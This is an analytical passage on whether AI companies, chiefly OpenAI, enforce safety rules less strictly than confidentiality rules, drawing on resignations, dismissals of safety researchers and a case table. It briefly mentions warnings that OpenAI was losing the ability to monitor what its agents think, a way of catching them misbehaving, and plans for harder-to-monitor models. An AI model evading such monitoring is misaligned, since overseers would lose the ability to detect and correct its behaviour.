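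Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI safety researcher, says he had argued for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think, which is one way to catch them misbehaving. A leader who hears a general warning like this and lets the work continue is making a decision about how the company does research and what risks it takes, and it may be a terrible one. Ignoring a warning is selective non-enforcement only if the warning concerned a particular person's breach and the leader ignored it because of who that person was.

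Several former employees say that OpenAI put products ahead of safety. Jan Leike, who had helped lead its research on controlling very capable AI, said when he resigned in 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He complained that his team was short of computing power, although OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. Campbell testified that OpenAI was very focused on research when she joined and became more like a product company over time. She also agreed, under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

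The most detailed criticism comes from David Robinson, who resigned in autumn 2026 after three and a half years at OpenAI. He had led the drafting of its current Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches. In his resignation essay, quoted at length on the blog thezvi, Robinson wrote that AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough". As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with experience of keeping aircraft or nuclear reactors safe. He wants AI companies to run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster.

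Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that the core of this criticism was "substantial and correct". He said practices that had worked a year earlier could no longer prevent serious incidents. His reply is better evidence than another complaint from a former employee, because he was agreeing with a critic of his own employer.

Others drew different lessons. Miles Brundage regretted having helped to popularise "iterative deployment", the practice of releasing models gradually and learning from how people use them. He thought it had given companies a licence to be sloppy and to ship products with flaws they knew about. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon replied that iterative deployment had been a massive success and would also be how people learned whether further scaling was too dangerous.

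Robinson argues that OpenAI as a whole lacks expertise and layers of protection, and that more rules won't fix this without a change in culture. In the passages thezvi quotes, he doesn't accuse any leader of letting a valued person break a rule. If he is right, OpenAI's rules may be too lax for everyone, and even perfectly fair enforcement wouldn't make the company safe.

### The four conditions applied to each case

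In the table, "documented" means the company has confirmed the point, "reported" means it comes from journalists who relied at least partly on unnamed sources, and "alleged" means a named person claims it.

| Case | The leader knew | The leader could have acted | The leader did not act | A less valued person fared or would have fared worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levandowski's altered software, 2011 | Reported for Taylor, unclear for anyone above him | Likely for Google, unclear for managers on the project | Reported | No evidence |
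| Grok, February 2025 | Documented | Likely | Unknown, apart from public criticism of an unnamed employee | No evidence |
| Grok, May 2025 | Documented | Likely | Unknown | No evidence |
| Altman's statement about legal clearance | Alleged under oath for Murati, unclear for the directors | Only the directors could, and the staff reversed their decision to dismiss him | Unclear whether the dismissal had anything to do with this statement | No evidence |
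| Microsoft's release of GPT-4 in India | Reported for the directors | Doubtful, because Microsoft was a partner | Unclear | Doesn't apply to a partner company |

Anthropic's late tests and the Hugging Face incident are missing from the table because there is no individual breach to assess.

The last column would be hard to fill even if favouritism were common. Companies seldom publish how they disciplined a junior engineer, and they have even less reason to reveal that they didn't discipline a senior one. A lawsuit might expose such a case, because an employee fired for a breach could try to show that a more valuable colleague had done the same and kept her job, and a court could order the company to produce the records.

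### Researchers whom OpenAI dismissed

The best-known dismissals of AI researchers were over confidential information. In April 2024 OpenAI reportedly dismissed safety researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for "allegedly leaking information". Transformer attributes this report to The Information, a technology news site.

Aschenbrenner later said in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the supposed leak was a document about preparing for advanced AI, which he had shared with three outside researchers for comment. He also said OpenAI had told him that it dismissed him instead of warning him partly because of a memo he had sent to board members about weak security. OpenAI has denied that the concerns he raised led to his dismissal.

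In October 2026 a similar dispute arose over OpenAI's firing of three more safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* reports that, according to OpenAI, a thorough investigation found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI also referred to a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, which it did not specify. It said the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the full statement, in which OpenAI's research leaders promise to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

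The researchers give a different account. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, the non-profit that investigated the Hugging Face incident. He wrote that OpenAI had told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. Balesni said that OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) quotes or summarises all these posts. Korbak and Balesni both believe that OpenAI really dismissed them for their work on safety.

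In a joint letter, the three fired OpenAI safety researchers denied being the source of a news article about the company's plans for models that would be harder to monitor. They said board members and senior executives had known about and discussed their outside contacts. Wang had once opened a sensitive email by accident and told an executive about it, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

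If people entitled to approve the contacts had done so in advance, the researchers had an authorised exception and there was no breach. The letter's phrase "in coordination and discussion with" the board could mean advance approval or something much looser. The letter also says that the three acted "within the working norms of the time", which sounds more like Gouldner's mock bureaucracy, in which everyone ignores a written rule until management has a reason to cite it. In that case, both sides could be telling the truth, OpenAI about what the policy said and the researchers about what people did.

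No firmer conclusion is possible because OpenAI has not disclosed part of its case. It may be withholding evidence of a serious breach because it normally keeps employment matters private. But a vague accusation is also convenient for an employer that wants to get rid of critics, since the accused can't answer it. Wang's email would be a good-faith mistake if her account is complete, but OpenAI says the letter is not complete.

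Specialist knowledge didn't protect these researchers. OpenAI dismissed them even though it said it had supported their work and placed enormous trust in them. They may have had less leverage than the people who build OpenAI's models, which would fit Shlegeris's description of safety staff who have to keep their colleagues' goodwill. But nobody outside OpenAI knows how hard the three were to replace.

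xAI faces a related allegation. Devin Kim, a former engineer, sued it in California in June 2026. He says that it dismissed him in September 2025 because he had repeatedly complained about the safety of Grok, shortly before he was due to present the problems to the company's leaders (Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026)). This is one side's claim in a lawsuit.

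### Whether companies enforce confidentiality more strictly than safety

Five people at OpenAI lost their jobs in disputes over information, but nobody in the cases here was dismissed for breaking a safety policy. This might suggest that AI companies care more about secrecy than about safety.

The earlier cost comparison gives a reason to expect this. In that example, the star's breach created $20m of expected harm, but punishing her was worth only $1m to the company because outsiders would bear 95% of the harm. If she had instead leaked a trade secret with the same expected harm, the company would bear nearly all of it, so preventing the leak would be worth about $20m, twice the expected cost of punishing her. A company that considered only its own interests would overlook the safety breach and punish the leak, even though she was equally valuable in both cases.

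Levandowski's career at Google seems to fit this pattern. He kept his role after he altered the software and a colleague was badly hurt. In August 2015 Urmson wrote to colleagues, "We need to fire Anthony Levandowski." Urmson had just heard that Levandowski was trying to assemble a group of Google employees to sell to Uber as a package. After Levandowski left, Waymo sued Uber over trade secrets it accused him of taking.

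But by 2015, unlike in 2011, Urmson was firmly in charge, and he testified that he had lost patience with Levandowski's "manipulations" and lack of commitment. By the time of the lawsuit, Levandowski had left, so Google no longer risked losing his work. His falling value to Google could explain the difference in treatment as easily as the type of rule. Even after Urmson's email in 2015, Google didn't act quickly, and Levandowski stayed until the following January.

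The OpenAI dismissals are hard to interpret for other reasons. All five people worked on safety, so the pattern is consistent with either hostility to safety staff or strictness about secrets. The public also hears mostly about disputed dismissals. A researcher who believes her employer punished her for her principles will probably write about it, but one fired for skipping a safety test has good reason to keep quiet.

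Each employee usually signs a contract to keep secrets, and computer systems record who opened which file. But many safety commitments are promises by the company as a whole, so when it breaks one there may be no individual to dismiss.

Counting dismissals can even mislead about which rules a company enforces more strictly. Suppose that in one year a company catches 40 employees breaching confidentiality and dismisses four of them, and catches five breaching its safety policies and dismisses one. Newspapers could report four dismissals over secrecy and only one over safety. Yet the company dismissed 10% of those it caught breaching confidentiality and 20% of those it caught breaching safety policies, so it was stricter about safety. These numbers are invented, and no AI company has published the real ones.

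A fair comparison would need one company's records of every breach it detected, including those that led to only a warning or no action. Researchers would then have to match the two kinds of breach on potential harm, whether the person acted deliberately, whether they reported it themselves and whether they had done it before. Harm is the hardest to match, because a leaked training method and a skipped test threaten different people.

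The records would also have to show how valuable each person was to the company when the breach happened. If leading model-builders and easily replaced staff all kept their jobs after safety breaches but lost them after leaks, the type of rule would explain the difference. If the model-builders kept their jobs even after leaks, while safety researchers lost theirs, the company's dependence on particular people would be the better explanation.
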